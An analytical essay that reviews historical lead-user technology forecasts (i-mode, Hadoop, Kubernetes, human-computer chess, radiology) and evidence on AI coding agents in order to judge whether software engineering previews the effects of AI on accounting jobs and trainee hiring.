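NTT DoCoMo, Japan's largest mobile operator, launched i-mode in February 1999. It put e-mail, news, games and simple web pages on an ordinary mobile phone. By January 2001 about 25 million people in Japan, a fifth of the population, used internet phones, and nearly 17 million of them used i-mode, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Is Trying to Turn Its Web Phone Craze*.

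Jeffrey Funk, in *The Mobile Internet Market*, written in 2000 at Kobe University, treated Japan as a source of data for the rest of the world. Funk advised American and European companies on the assumption that their customers would behave in much the same way:

- The first heavy users would be young people killing time with ringtones, horoscopes and games, and not people who already used the internet heavily on computers.
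- Successful services would be simple enough for a small screen.
- Customers would want to pay for the data they used instead of the minutes they were connected.
- Operators should collect small payments for content through the phone bill, as DoCoMo did for a 9% fee.

Forecasts for Japan itself turned out well. In 2000 the Mail & Guardian projected from i-mode's growth rate that it would overtake America Online, then the leading internet portal, by mid-2002. By then i-mode had about 34 million subscribers, close to America Online's total.

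DoCoMo's i-mode service did badly abroad. The company invested about 1.8 trillion yen in foreign companies, mostly mobile operators, and within a few years had written off more than 80% of it. Much of that loss came from the collapse of telecom shares, but i-mode also attracted few customers abroad. SlashData's *i-mode the beginning of the end* (2007) reports that over 90% of DoCoMo's own subscribers used i-mode, while the share was typically below 5% in the 17 countries that had imported it. In July 2007 operators in Britain, Australia and the Netherlands announced that they were withdrawing the service or cutting it back. ITPro's *O2 to axe failed UK i-mode service* notes that O2, the British operator, had launched it less than two years before.

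O2 blamed i-mode's poor results on the small choice of phones, as it offered 12 models with i-mode and more than 240 with ordinary browsers. DoCoMo could tell manufacturers what to build for Japan, but each foreign operator wrote its own specification and ordered too few phones to interest a manufacturer.

Wireless Watch Japan's *Failure to execute doesn't mean i-mode is dead (yet)* argued that O2 and the Australian operator Telstra had simply run i-mode badly, and that Bouygues Telecom in France promoted its content providers much better. Better management helped, since about 20% of Bouygues's customers had an i-mode phone. But only half of those customers actively used the service, according to figures that SlashData quotes, so even the best foreign operator reached about a tenth of its subscribers.

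Part of the problem was foreseeable. In January 2001 the Los Angeles Times reported that only a third of Japanese homes had a computer, compared with more than half of American homes. Americans also spent far less time on crowded trains. Japan was ahead partly because its people had fewer other ways to get online, and that reason was weaker in the countries expected to follow.

The forecast was still right about the direction, since people almost everywhere now use the internet on their phones, but only half right about the form. Games, data charges and payment through a single account all became normal, as did the electronic wallets and moving maps that Japanese companies were planning in 2001, but cut-down pages on a menu controlled by the operator did not. Apple's iPhone, which went on sale in June 2007, displayed ordinary web pages, and its app store gave Apple the role that DoCoMo had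 played in Japan, for a much larger fee. IntoMobile puts app stores' fees at 25–30%.

Funk had noticed some of i-mode's weaknesses. He expected bigger screens to allow richer content, and he thought DoCoMo's ban on links from its official sites to unofficial ones might let America and Europe overtake Japan in areas such as comparison shopping. His analysis of where i-mode might fail has held up better than his advice to copy it.

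One American entrepreneur told the Los Angeles Times that Japan was "a couple of years ahead of the rest of the world". Mobile internet had reached more than a fifth of Japan's population by January 2001. Surveys by the Pew Research Center found that 24% of American adults had gone online with a phone or other handheld device by December 2007, so the United States probably reached that level six or seven years after Japan. The two figures don't measure exactly the same thing, but no reasonable adjustment would reduce the lag to two years.

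### Google's cluster software

In the early 2000s Google had far more data than one computer could handle, so its engineers wrote software that made thousands of cheap machines work as one. They published papers on two of these systems in 2003 and 2004. One stored very large files across many machines. The other, MapReduce, split a calculation into pieces, sent them to different machines, restarted any that failed and combined the results.

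Programmers outside Google built a free version called Hadoop, which became a separate project in 2006. Many companies concluded that they would eventually need the kind of system Google already used. Hortonworks, founded in 2011 to sell support for Hadoop, told customers that Hadoop would process more than half the world's data by the end of 2015. Few other forecasts in these five cases included both a quantity and a date.

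The forecast was badly wrong. Nobody measured the share of the world's data that Hadoop handled, but when the research firm Gartner surveyed 284 of its members in 2015, only 26% were using Hadoop or experimenting with it. More than half had no plans to invest in it. Hortonworks merged with its main rival in 2019.

Most companies never had Google's problem of processing more data than one server could handle. In 2012, researchers at Microsoft found that the median job on clusters at Microsoft and Yahoo involved less than 14 gigabytes of data, and that 90% of the jobs on one Facebook cluster involved less than 100 gigabytes. A single good server could hold that much in memory.

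Ozan Onay turned this into a general objection in a 2017 essay, "You Are Not Google". He described a company that chose to handle a few dozen transactions a day with Kafka, a system LinkedIn had designed for enormous streams of messages. He observed that a person could have written that many transactions down in a book. He advised engineers to understand their own problem and list several solutions before considering a famous company's tool, and then to find out what problem the tool was designed to solve.

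In June 2014 Urs Hölzle, who ran Google's technical infrastructure, said that the lead user, Google, had also largely stopped using MapReduce. Other companies were still installing copies of the method Google had invented. Anyone who visits a lead user should therefore ask which of its current practices it plans to replace, since a paper about a system already several years old won't include those plans.

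Onay's objection would have led to the wrong forecast about another of Google's systems. For about a decade Google had used an internal program called Borg to decide which machine should run which piece of software. In 2014 it released Kubernetes, a free system based on the same ideas. Kubernetes manages containers, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. In January 2026 the foundation that oversees Kubernetes reported that 82% of surveyed organisations that used containers ran Kubernetes in production, up from 66% in 2023.

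That percentage leaves out organisations that don't use containers, and the foundation's surveys mostly reach people already interested in its projects. The programming site Stack Overflow surveys a wider range of developers, and fewer than 30% of those in its 2025 survey had recently worked with Kubernetes. Kubernetes is a standard tool for large online systems, but plenty of software runs without it.

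Kubernetes succeeded partly because it met a more common need than processing data at Google's scale. Few companies had that much data, but by the late 2010s thousands had dozens of separate programs to update without interrupting service. Cloud providers also began to run Kubernetes for their customers, so a company could use it without hiring engineers like Google's. Similarly, companies that needed large-scale data processing could rent a cloud data warehouse instead of maintaining a Hadoop cluster.

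Google gave Kubernetes away and promoted it because it wanted other companies to work in a way that suited its cloud business. A forecaster should raise the probability of transfer when a lead user has the means and the motive to spread a practice, but the result is then weaker evidence of whether the practice would have spread without help.

### Human and computer chess teams

Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a new kind of game that let each player consult a computer. The match ended 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

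In 2005 a website held a chess tournament that people and computers could enter in any combination. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had machines. Kasparov concluded in a 2010 essay in the *New York Review of Books* that a weak human with a machine and a better process had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

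Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, in *Race Against the Machine* (2011), and Tyler Cowen, in *Average Is Over* (2013), treated this as a preview of many other jobs. Chess was a reasonable lead field because computers had overtaken the best players long before they overtook the best people in most occupations.

The human contribution didn't last. In a 2014 chess tournament, teams of people and engines won 53 games and unaided engines won 42. If each win had been equally likely to go to either side, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in ten, so the result is weak evidence that people were helping. An unaided engine won a similar tournament in 2017. Later that year DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess in hours and then beaten Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, in 100 games without a loss.

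People therefore improved on the machines' play for roughly 10 to 20 years after Deep Blue's victory. It is hard to say exactly when they stopped, because a person who still added something would now have few chances to show it. Even in correspondence chess, where players may consult engines for days over each move, most top-level games are now draws.

Evidence from other kinds of work fits the later history of chess better than Kasparov's account of 2005. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone. Combining them helped when the people were better at the task than the AI, and hurt when the AI was better. It also tended to hurt on decision tasks, but results were better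 on tasks such as writing.

A medical trial published the same year found a similar pattern. Fifty American doctors worked through written cases, and those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnosis, against 74% for the rest. When the researchers ran GPT-4 on the cases without a doctor, it scored about 90%. The doctors underestimated GPT-4 and often didn't follow its advice.

Both results come from older AI. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined date from 2020 to mid-2023, and today's systems are better than people at more tasks. If the same relationship holds, adding a person will now reduce accuracy more often than it did in those experiments. However, most participants had little training in working with AI, whereas Kasparov's claim was about teams with a good process. A chess engine also has all the relevant information on the board. An accountant may know that a client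 is about to sell a warehouse, but an AI system can't take that into account unless somebody enters it.

Forecasters who used chess as a model were right that people would work alongside AI, as many now do. But they mistook one stage of a changing field for its final state. In 2005, chess engines were improving every year while human players were not, so a forecaster could have asked how long people would still contribute. The accounting partners should ask the same about any division of labor they see in a software team.

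### Why five cases cannot give a success rate

All five forecasts were at least partly right about direction, and none of those with a date was right about timing. The evidence can't support the conclusion that lead users nearly always show where a field is going, or that they never show when it will get there.

These cases are well known because something striking happened in them. Suppose forecasters made 100 predictions from lead users and 20 came true. If people still talk about half of the successes but only one in 20 of the failures, they will remember ten successes and four failures, an apparent success rate of 71% instead of 20%. Selective memory can also make failure look more common than it was. i-mode's failure abroad is memorable because the service did so well in Japan, while few people would remember a dull service that failed everywhere.

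As with the forecasts of military technology, a loose definition can make a wrong forecast count as correct. "Business will use AI" is correct if any kind of AI counts and the forecast has 35 years to come true, but wrong if it means that most large companies would rely on rule-based expert systems by 1998.

Five forecasts are also too few to estimate a success rate. Even if they were a random sample and four of the five had succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. They also aren't independent, since all five come from computing and several share a cause, such as the falling price of hardware.

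A fair sample would have to start from a list made before the outcomes were known. Gill's study is the closest model, because the 1987 catalogue included systems that were about to fail, though it would still have missed those that companies had already dropped or never mentioned. For forecasts, a researcher could take every issue of a few trade journals from, say, 1985 to 2015, collect each prediction that names a group to watch, a practice and a field that will follow, and draw about 100 at random. The margin of error on the success rate would then be about ten percentage points either way.

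One group should then turn each prediction into a question with a clear answer, without looking up what happened, and another group should answer the questions. Predictions without a date should stay in the sample, with a note that their timing can't be scored, because the share of forecasters who avoid dates is worth knowing.

The researcher would also need to forecast each question from a base rate or by extending a trend, for comparison. A 60% success rate would be impressive if base rates predicted only 30% of the outcomes correctly, but not if they predicted 70%. Finally, the researcher should list the lead users' practices that nobody made predictions about. A forecaster who visited Google in 2004 would have seen many practices besides MapReduce, and the method is useful only if it helps pick out the ones that will spread.

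### Verdicts

The table has seven rows because software factories and Google's software each involved two separate forecasts.

| Forecast | Direction | Form | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| McIlroy's software components | Right | Partly right: catalogues of parts, but many are free and come from users | No date given; took about 40 years |
| Software factories | Partly right: tools, testing and reuse spread | Mostly wrong: few companies outside Japan organized as factories | No date given |
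| Expert systems throughout business | Right in the long run | Wrong: most later systems learned from data | About 30 years too early |
| i-mode as the world's mobile internet | Right | Partly right: games and central payment, but not operators' menus | Too early: a lag of six or seven years, not two |
| Hadoop for most of the world's data | Partly right: large-scale processing spread | Mostly wrong: many companies rented simpler services | Wrong: far from half by 2015 |
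| Google's container management, as Kubernetes | Right for large online systems | Right, though often run by a cloud provider | No date given |
| Chess teams as a model for work with AI | Right that people would work with AI | Wrong as a lasting rule: engines came to do as well or better alone | No date given; the human advantage lasted 10 to 20 years |

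## Software engineers as a preview of other knowledge work

The accounting partners use software engineers to predict the future of office work. Two essays from 2026 do the same, but their conclusions are nearly opposite. In February, Shumer (2026) warned lawyers, accountants and doctors in *Something big is happening in AI* that AI would soon do their jobs better than they could, as it already did his. In June, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argued in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that AI has not replaced programmers, so most other professionals are probably safer still.

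### Shumer's forecast

Matt Shumer says that he and other tech workers are reporting what has already happened to them, "not making predictions". On a typical Monday, he describes an app in plain English and leaves his computer for four hours. An AI agent writes tens of thousands of lines of code, opens the app, clicks through it and corrects what doesn't work. Shumer then tests the app, which he says is usually perfect.

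His forecast rests on three premises:

1. AI can now do the technical part of a software job without corrections.
2. AI is "a general substitute for cognitive work", so it improves at law and accounting while it improves at code.
3. Other office workers will have the same experience within one to five years.

Shumer takes his estimate of the lag from "the people building these systems" rather than measuring it. His main evidence from outside software comes from the managing partner of a large law firm, who spends hours a day using AI and compares it to a team of associates. That lawyer could be a lead user in a target field, but one enthusiast's experience can't show what other lawyers will do.

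Shumer is the chief executive of OthersideAI, which sells AI writing tools, and he also invests in AI, both of which he mentions. These roles explain why he saw the change early, but they also give him a reason to describe it dramatically. His example is an unusually easy case, a new app with no existing customers or old code. Stinebrickner-Kauffman's *First, They Came for the Software Engineers…* reports on interviews in early 2025 with more than 25 engineers, managers and others, who saw the biggest gains on small, well-defined new projects. Agents have improved greatly since then, but changing a system that thousands of people rely on is still different from building a new app.

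Shumer thinks regulation and the need for a licensed person to sign will slow AI down in some fields, although he says they are not "permanent shields".

### Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists at Princeton. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI is more capable in software than in any other profession, programmers have adopted it very quickly, and regulation hardly restricts them.
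2. Even so, AI has not caused mass layoffs of software engineers.
3. This is because AI mainly speeds up the middle of the job, and people still have to decide what to build and answer for the result.
4. Most other knowledge work has the same structure and more regulation.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe software engineering as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Deciding includes working out what users need and writing a specification. Delivering includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility. Earlier studies found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time writing code, so much of the job would remain even if code could be written instantly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect future engineers to resemble crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting.

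They also have a position to defend. They have argued since 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread slowly, and their newsletter has that name. If companies replaced most of their programmers with AI, that would be strong evidence against their view. They give no date by which their forecast could be proven wrong.

The essays conflict less than their titles suggest. On the Monday he describes, Shumer decided what to build and tested the result, the two parts of the job that Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep. The three disagree mainly about whether people will still need to do those parts when agents can test their own work.

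| | Shumer | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence from software** | His own work | Layoffs, employment and finished software |
| **What will carry over** | AI's ability to do the work | The need for people to decide and to answer for results |
| **Date** | Between 2027 and 2031 | None |
| **What would count against it** | In 2031, AI still needs frequent correction in most professions | Companies routinely release important software that nobody has specified or checked |

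### What the layoffs show

Narayanan and Kapoor examined layoff announcements that seemed to show AI replacing programmers. The payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026 and credited AI, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was short of money. Snap's cuts followed pressure from an activist investor. When Intuit cut 3,000 jobs, its chief executive denied that AI had anything to do with it.

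New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether automation was a cause. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 affected workers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies may have reasons not to report automation, and cite research suggesting that AI reduces employment mainly through slower hiring. If so, layoff notices would miss most of the effect, and the fact that they rarely report automation is only weak support for the second premise.

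Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% had made them because of AI already in use. They see this as evidence that executives believe exaggerated stories. But cuts made in anticipation of AI eliminate jobs even if the forecast is wrong, so the accounting partners should allow for what other firms' managers believe about agents, as well as what agents can do.

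### More code but few more releases

The best evidence for the sandwich comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared their output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

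Narayanan and Kapoor summarize the result as eight times as much code and 30% more releases, meaning finished versions of a program. Those two figures come from different comparisons:

| AI tools adopted | Lines of code | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete only | 3.3 times | +10% |
| Effect of interactive agents alone | 8.4 times | +20% |
| All generations of tools together | 17.3 times | +30% |

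Matching the figures correctly makes the contrast even larger. Demirer and colleagues explain it with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. (At zero, extra code would be useless without extra human effort.) With that value, and with human effort held fixed, the gain at the next stage is:

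**Gain in next stage's output = (θ × A^(−3) + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)**

A is the factor by which the amount of code rises. θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output would initially rise if there were 1% more code. If θ is 0.5, then:

| Amount of code | Output of the next stage |
|---|---|
| 2 times | +21% |
| 8 times | +26% |
| Unlimited | +26% |

Almost all the benefit comes from the first doubling. Under the simpler formula that METR applied to Anthropic's output, eight times as much code would yield 2.8 times as much finished work, so a forecast depends heavily on how well extra drafts can make up for scarce reviewers.

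The limit applies only while agents help only with the early stages of the work. In the same model, a tool that helps at a later stage adds more to final output because its benefit passes through fewer bottlenecks. An agent that could reliably review code would therefore weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's case, even if it wrote no code.

Developers could produce much more without raising the releases figure, because a release can contain one improvement or many, and many teams release on a schedule. Agents may also write wordier code, which would inflate the numbers in the first column. The data come mainly from public projects, leave out most of the software that companies write for themselves, and cover tools only up to early 2026. Among early users of Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, output rose sharply when a better model arrived in late 2025.

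Later data from inside companies show the same bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analyzed 300 million work events at 718 firms, up to March 2026. After firms adopted agents, their engineers wrote 30% more code, but the number of completed tasks and projects did not rise significantly. The estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of changes.

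The 30% is far below the increases on GitHub, partly because it averages over everyone at a firm, including people who hardly used the agents. That makes it the better guide for an accounting firm that buys agents for all its staff.

### What has happened to programmers' jobs

*Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) reports that the United States had a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's second premise, but it doesn't show how many developers there would have been without AI.

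In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026) try to answer that question for the Federal Reserve. They studied a broader group of about 5.7 million people in jobs that require a lot of programming. Employment in these jobs grew by almost 5% a year before ChatGPT and by about 1% a year afterwards. Some of the slowdown could have come from trouble in the industries that employ programmers, so Crane and Soto calculated how employment would have changed if programmers had kept a constant share of jobs in each industry. Actual growth was still about three percentage points a year slower than that estimate. Over three years, this adds up to roughly 500,000 fewer programming jobs.

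Crane and Soto warn against reading this as 500,000 jobs destroyed by AI. Many of those people will have found other work, and a tax change in 2022 also made it more expensive to employ developers. When Crane and Soto made their group of occupations a quarter larger or smaller, about half the results lost statistical significance. A test for turning points also identified one in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The slowdown is probably real, but how much of it AI caused is uncertain.

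Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment at firms that adopted agents. Their estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but for engineers they rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%. A firm that planned to hire ten trainees a year could hire fewer and stay well within that margin.

Hiring has weakened more than employment. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reports that US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, down from 239,000 at the 2022 peak. Engineering vacancies at tech companies grew by 15% in 2025 but by only 2.5% in the year to November 2026. Product managers, who decide what a team should build, have done better. Their share of hiring for five core roles rose from 16% in 2021 to 21%, as one would expect if deciding had become scarcer relative to coding.

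The partners' decision concerns trainees, and the signs from software are worse for junior staff. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that employment of young US developers has fallen by 20% even though software vacancies have risen by 15%, though the two changes may cover different periods. One manager told Stinebrickner-Kauffman that AI wasn't yet making the team more productive, but executives had changed their hiring plans because they expected AI to do junior jobs within a year.

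AI is unlikely to be the only reason engineering jobs are scarce. A training school for programmers said they were just as scarce in finance, where some employers banned AI tools. Still, a forecaster who asked only whether AI had replaced programmers would answer no and miss what matters most for the firm's plan.

### Why other professions may be less protected

Narayanan and Kapoor's fourth premise is that other professions are "likely to be even more cushioned". This follows only if software engineers are at least as vulnerable as other professionals in every way that matters. They are less protected by regulation, but may be better protected by demand for their work.

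When software gets cheaper, customers buy much more of it. Bessen estimates that the amount of software produced rises by about 9.3% a year, while output per developer has risen by 6.0% a year since 2022. The number of developers needed therefore grows by 1.093 / 1.06 − 1, or about 3% a year. In general:

**Change in jobs = (1 + growth in output) / (1 + growth in output per worker) − 1**

A business needs only one tax return a year, however cheap returns become. If agents help each accountant do 50% more work but clients want only 20% more, the number of accounting jobs falls by 20% (1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8). The number of jobs would stay the same only if clients wanted 50% more work. They might, if reconciliations become daily instead of monthly and small businesses start buying advice they couldn't previously afford. Bessen has decades of evidence of this kind for software, but nobody has it for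 accounting.

Bessen warns that other occupations could lose many jobs for this reason. Software jobs may not stay protected either. Textile employment grew for about a century while machines made cloth cheaper, then fell once people had as much cloth as they wanted. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about farming, where demand for calories is limited, but they don't ask which professions are more like farming than like software.

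### Why AI learned to code first

A task is verifiable if someone can check its result easily and reliably. Code is unusually verifiable because a computer can run it and test whether it works. Developers of AI systems can therefore train a model by letting it attempt a programming task many times and reinforcing the attempts that pass the tests. A programmer who uses the finished model can also run tests before accepting its work.

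The two advantages don't always go together. A tax authority can tell an AI company whether thousands of old returns were correct, which would help with training, but an accountant still can't instantly check a new one. Software tests also miss faults. Narayanan and Kapoor cite SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between volunteer developers and coding agents, in which only 44% of the agents' code ended up in the developers' saved work. Code written with little human supervision introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code written by people alone.

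Stinebrickner-Kauffman gives three other reasons why AI should affect programming early. AI companies employ programmers and so understand the work, programmers have published huge amounts of code with explanations, and AI companies want to automate their own research. Light regulation is a fifth reason.

| Advantage of software | Position in accounting | What could close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap checks** | Good for matching payments to bank records, poor for estimating which customers won't pay | Better automatic checks, or agents reliable enough to check by sampling |
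| **Public training data** | Most ledgers and working papers are private | Firms recording their own work, or AI companies paying accountants for examples |
| **Builders who know the work** | AI companies employ few accountants | Hiring specialists, or accountants building their own tools with coding agents |
| **A reason to automate it first** | Accounting doesn't directly speed up AI research | A large market once coding tools are established |
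| **Light regulation** | Only licensed people may sign some work | A change in the law, which is unlikely to be quick |

AI companies can spend money to overcome the second and third obstacles. The last depends on governments, so progress in AI alone may not remove it. The partners should expect agents to prepare work for signature long before they can sign it themselves.

### Scores on freelance work

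Shumer's second premise would be false if AI were skilled only at tasks that a computer can check. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) offers a test by giving agents real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, product design and video animation, and having people judge whether the results are at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its Fable 5.2 model reached 41.3% in November 2026, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each reached about 21%.

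This is strong evidence that AI is improving quickly outside programming. It is weaker evidence about whole jobs, because a freelance project comes with a written brief, which means somebody has already made most of the decisions, and the client still has to judge the result.

Whether a given success rate saves time depends on the cost of checking. Suppose a person checks every result and redoes the failures from scratch. If both quantities are shares of the time the job takes by hand, then:

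**Time saved = success rate − cost of checking**

| Success rate | Checking costs 5% | Checking costs 20% | Checking costs 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | −2.5% | −17.5% | −97.5% |
| 41.3% | 36.3% | 21.3% | −58.7% |

At the 2025 success rate, delegation wasted time in all three cases. At the 2026 rate, it saves time when checking is quick or moderately slow. When people can check a result only by redoing the work, even a perfect agent saves no time until they stop checking every result. Auditors already examine samples of transactions instead of all of them, so they may be more willing than most professionals to make that change. The formula understates the benefit of delegation in one respect, because a person can often repair a failed attempt in less time than it takes to start again.

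In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it transformative, but think human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects.

The distance between two benchmarks can grow in score while staying about the same in time. FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Its best score was 2.0% in late 2024 and 40.7% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, and reached 94% by September 2026. The freelance index was at 2.5% in October 2025 and 41.3% in November 2026. The gap in scores widened from about 38 points to 53 in roughly a year, but the freelance index reached both about 2% and about 41% roughly a year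 after FrontierMath did.

The tests differ so much in difficulty that this one-year lag could be a coincidence, and it isn't a sound basis for forecasts about accounting. But it does show that a gap in scores can widen while open-ended work stays a fixed time behind, so the "chasm" alone can't settle which of the two essays is right.

### Which occupations use AI

Programmers have a large lead in using AI, but its size varies by product. In Anthropic's data from early 2025, which Crane and Soto reproduce, computer and mathematical occupations accounted for more than a third of queries to Claude but only 3.4% of the US workforce. Business and financial occupations, which include accountants, accounted for about 6% of queries, close to their share of the workforce. Relative to their numbers, the first group used Claude roughly ten times as much as the second. But a ChatGPT study that Crane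 and Soto cite found that only 4.2% of consumer messages concerned programming.

Some of the difference arises because many people use ChatGPT for personal matters and programmers particularly like Claude. Anthropic also matched queries to occupations by content, so an accountant who asked for a spreadsheet script could count as a programmer. The partners shouldn't infer from either company's figures that accountants are a fixed number of years behind programmers.

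Software engineering's lead in AI use appears larger for agents than for chatbots. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through its service for developers, while finance and most other fields had small shares. *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills* (Salivio, 2026) reports on a survey of European IT professionals in which 94% said their workplace used AI tools and 59% said it used them extensively. The 59% figure is more useful as a comparison because it excludes workplaces with only minimal use.

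### AI companies' staff as lead users

AI companies also study their own employees, who are lead users even compared with other software workers. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they used Claude for about 60% of their work and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. But more than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work. Respondents also estimated that nobody would otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude.

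METR's trials showed that developers can badly misjudge their own speed, so two of these results are more useful for forecasting than the productivity estimate. People who used AI for most of their work still supervised it closely, which fits the sandwich. Extra work also took up some of the time saved, which fits Bessen's explanation for the growing number of developers.

AI-written code still needed supervision a year later. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but a person had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn’t Building Itself Yet*.

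Employees of companies that sell AI have every reason to adapt their work to it, and they get help from the people who build the models. Ordinary software companies are therefore a better guide for an accounting firm.

Anthropic is also trying to extend the practice to other fields. After noticing that people were using Claude Code for work other than programming, it released Cowork in January 2026. This version lets office workers give an agent access to a folder and describe a task. Anthropic soon added packages for particular kinds of work, including one for finance that covers reconciling accounts.

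This sequence fits the pattern von Hippel described, in which users put a product to a new use and the manufacturer then builds a version for everyone else. It gives the partners evidence that some office workers already needed such a tool. The new version also removes one cause of delay, since an accountant no longer has to use a programmer's tool. But Anthropic is promoting the practice, as Google promoted Kubernetes, so early adoption is weaker evidence of demand. The partners should ask how many firms still use Cowork for reconciliations after six months, rather than how many have tried it.

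### Did people near the frontier forecast better?

Shumer relies on the timelines of people who build AI, and the record of the past two years partly supports that choice. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

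Todd was also too cautious, expecting a top FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had already reached $100 billion by July.

Other scorecards are less one-sided. In the survey that Epoch AI checked, the median forecast for the end-of-2025 FrontierMath score was 40%, which was almost exactly right. Forecasts for most other benchmarks were fairly close, though respondents underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 points. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own detailed scenario of very rapid progress. They first estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, then revised that estimate to about 75%.

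People close to the frontier therefore seem to have predicted what AI would be able to do better than outsiders did, though they tended to expect it too soon. They have been less accurate about changes in how people work. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks two such forecasts as missed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that agents would join the workforce that year. The site grades the highest-profile forecasts, so its overall success rate of one in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

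Todd suggests that when company leaders expect something in six months, we should assume it will take between six and 18. Stretching Shumer's one to five years in the same way gives one to 15 years, or 2027 to 2041. This is a rough estimate, because Todd's rule comes from much shorter forecasts, but it shows that Shumer's dates are little help for a hiring plan that ends in 2029.

Company leaders also have an advantage over programmers because they see models before release. A programmer who uses agents all day knows what today's agents do well and where they fail. The partners should ask programmers about today's agents and use the leaders' forecasts, with a delay added, to judge what agents will be able to do in 2029.

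### Radiologists ten years after Hinton's forecast

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the best-known forecast that AI would replace a profession. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, because AI would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

Both periods have now passed. In 2025, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American training programs had offered a record 1,208 radiology positions that year and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Radiologists earned an average of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. This happened even though American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI tools for radiology. In one study, radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as talking to other doctors and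 patients, supervising scans and teaching.

Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Narayanan and Kapoor see radiology as another case of forecasters overlooking the parts of a job that AI doesn't do. Hospitals also kept ordering more scans, which helped sustain demand for radiologists.

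Hinton based his 2016 forecast about radiologists on what AI could do with images, not on lead users. If he had looked for a hospital that already worked without radiologists, he would have found none, which would have given him a reason to doubt his dates. The accounting partners are in a better position because they can observe thousands of software teams that already work with agents. But those teams are evidence for a future in which people supervise agents, and there is still little to observe of one in which agents work unsupervised.

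The partners also face a smaller version of the decision Hinton wanted hospitals to make. An American radiologist needs about nine years of training after college, so a country that stopped training them in 2016 would have been short of them in 2025. Accountants train faster, but a firm that takes no trainees in 2027 will have nobody with two years' experience in 2029 unless it hires from elsewhere, and it may not find anyone if its competitors have made the same cut. Stinebrickner-Kauffman asked people in software where experienced engineers would come from once companies stopped hiring junior ones, and none had an answer.
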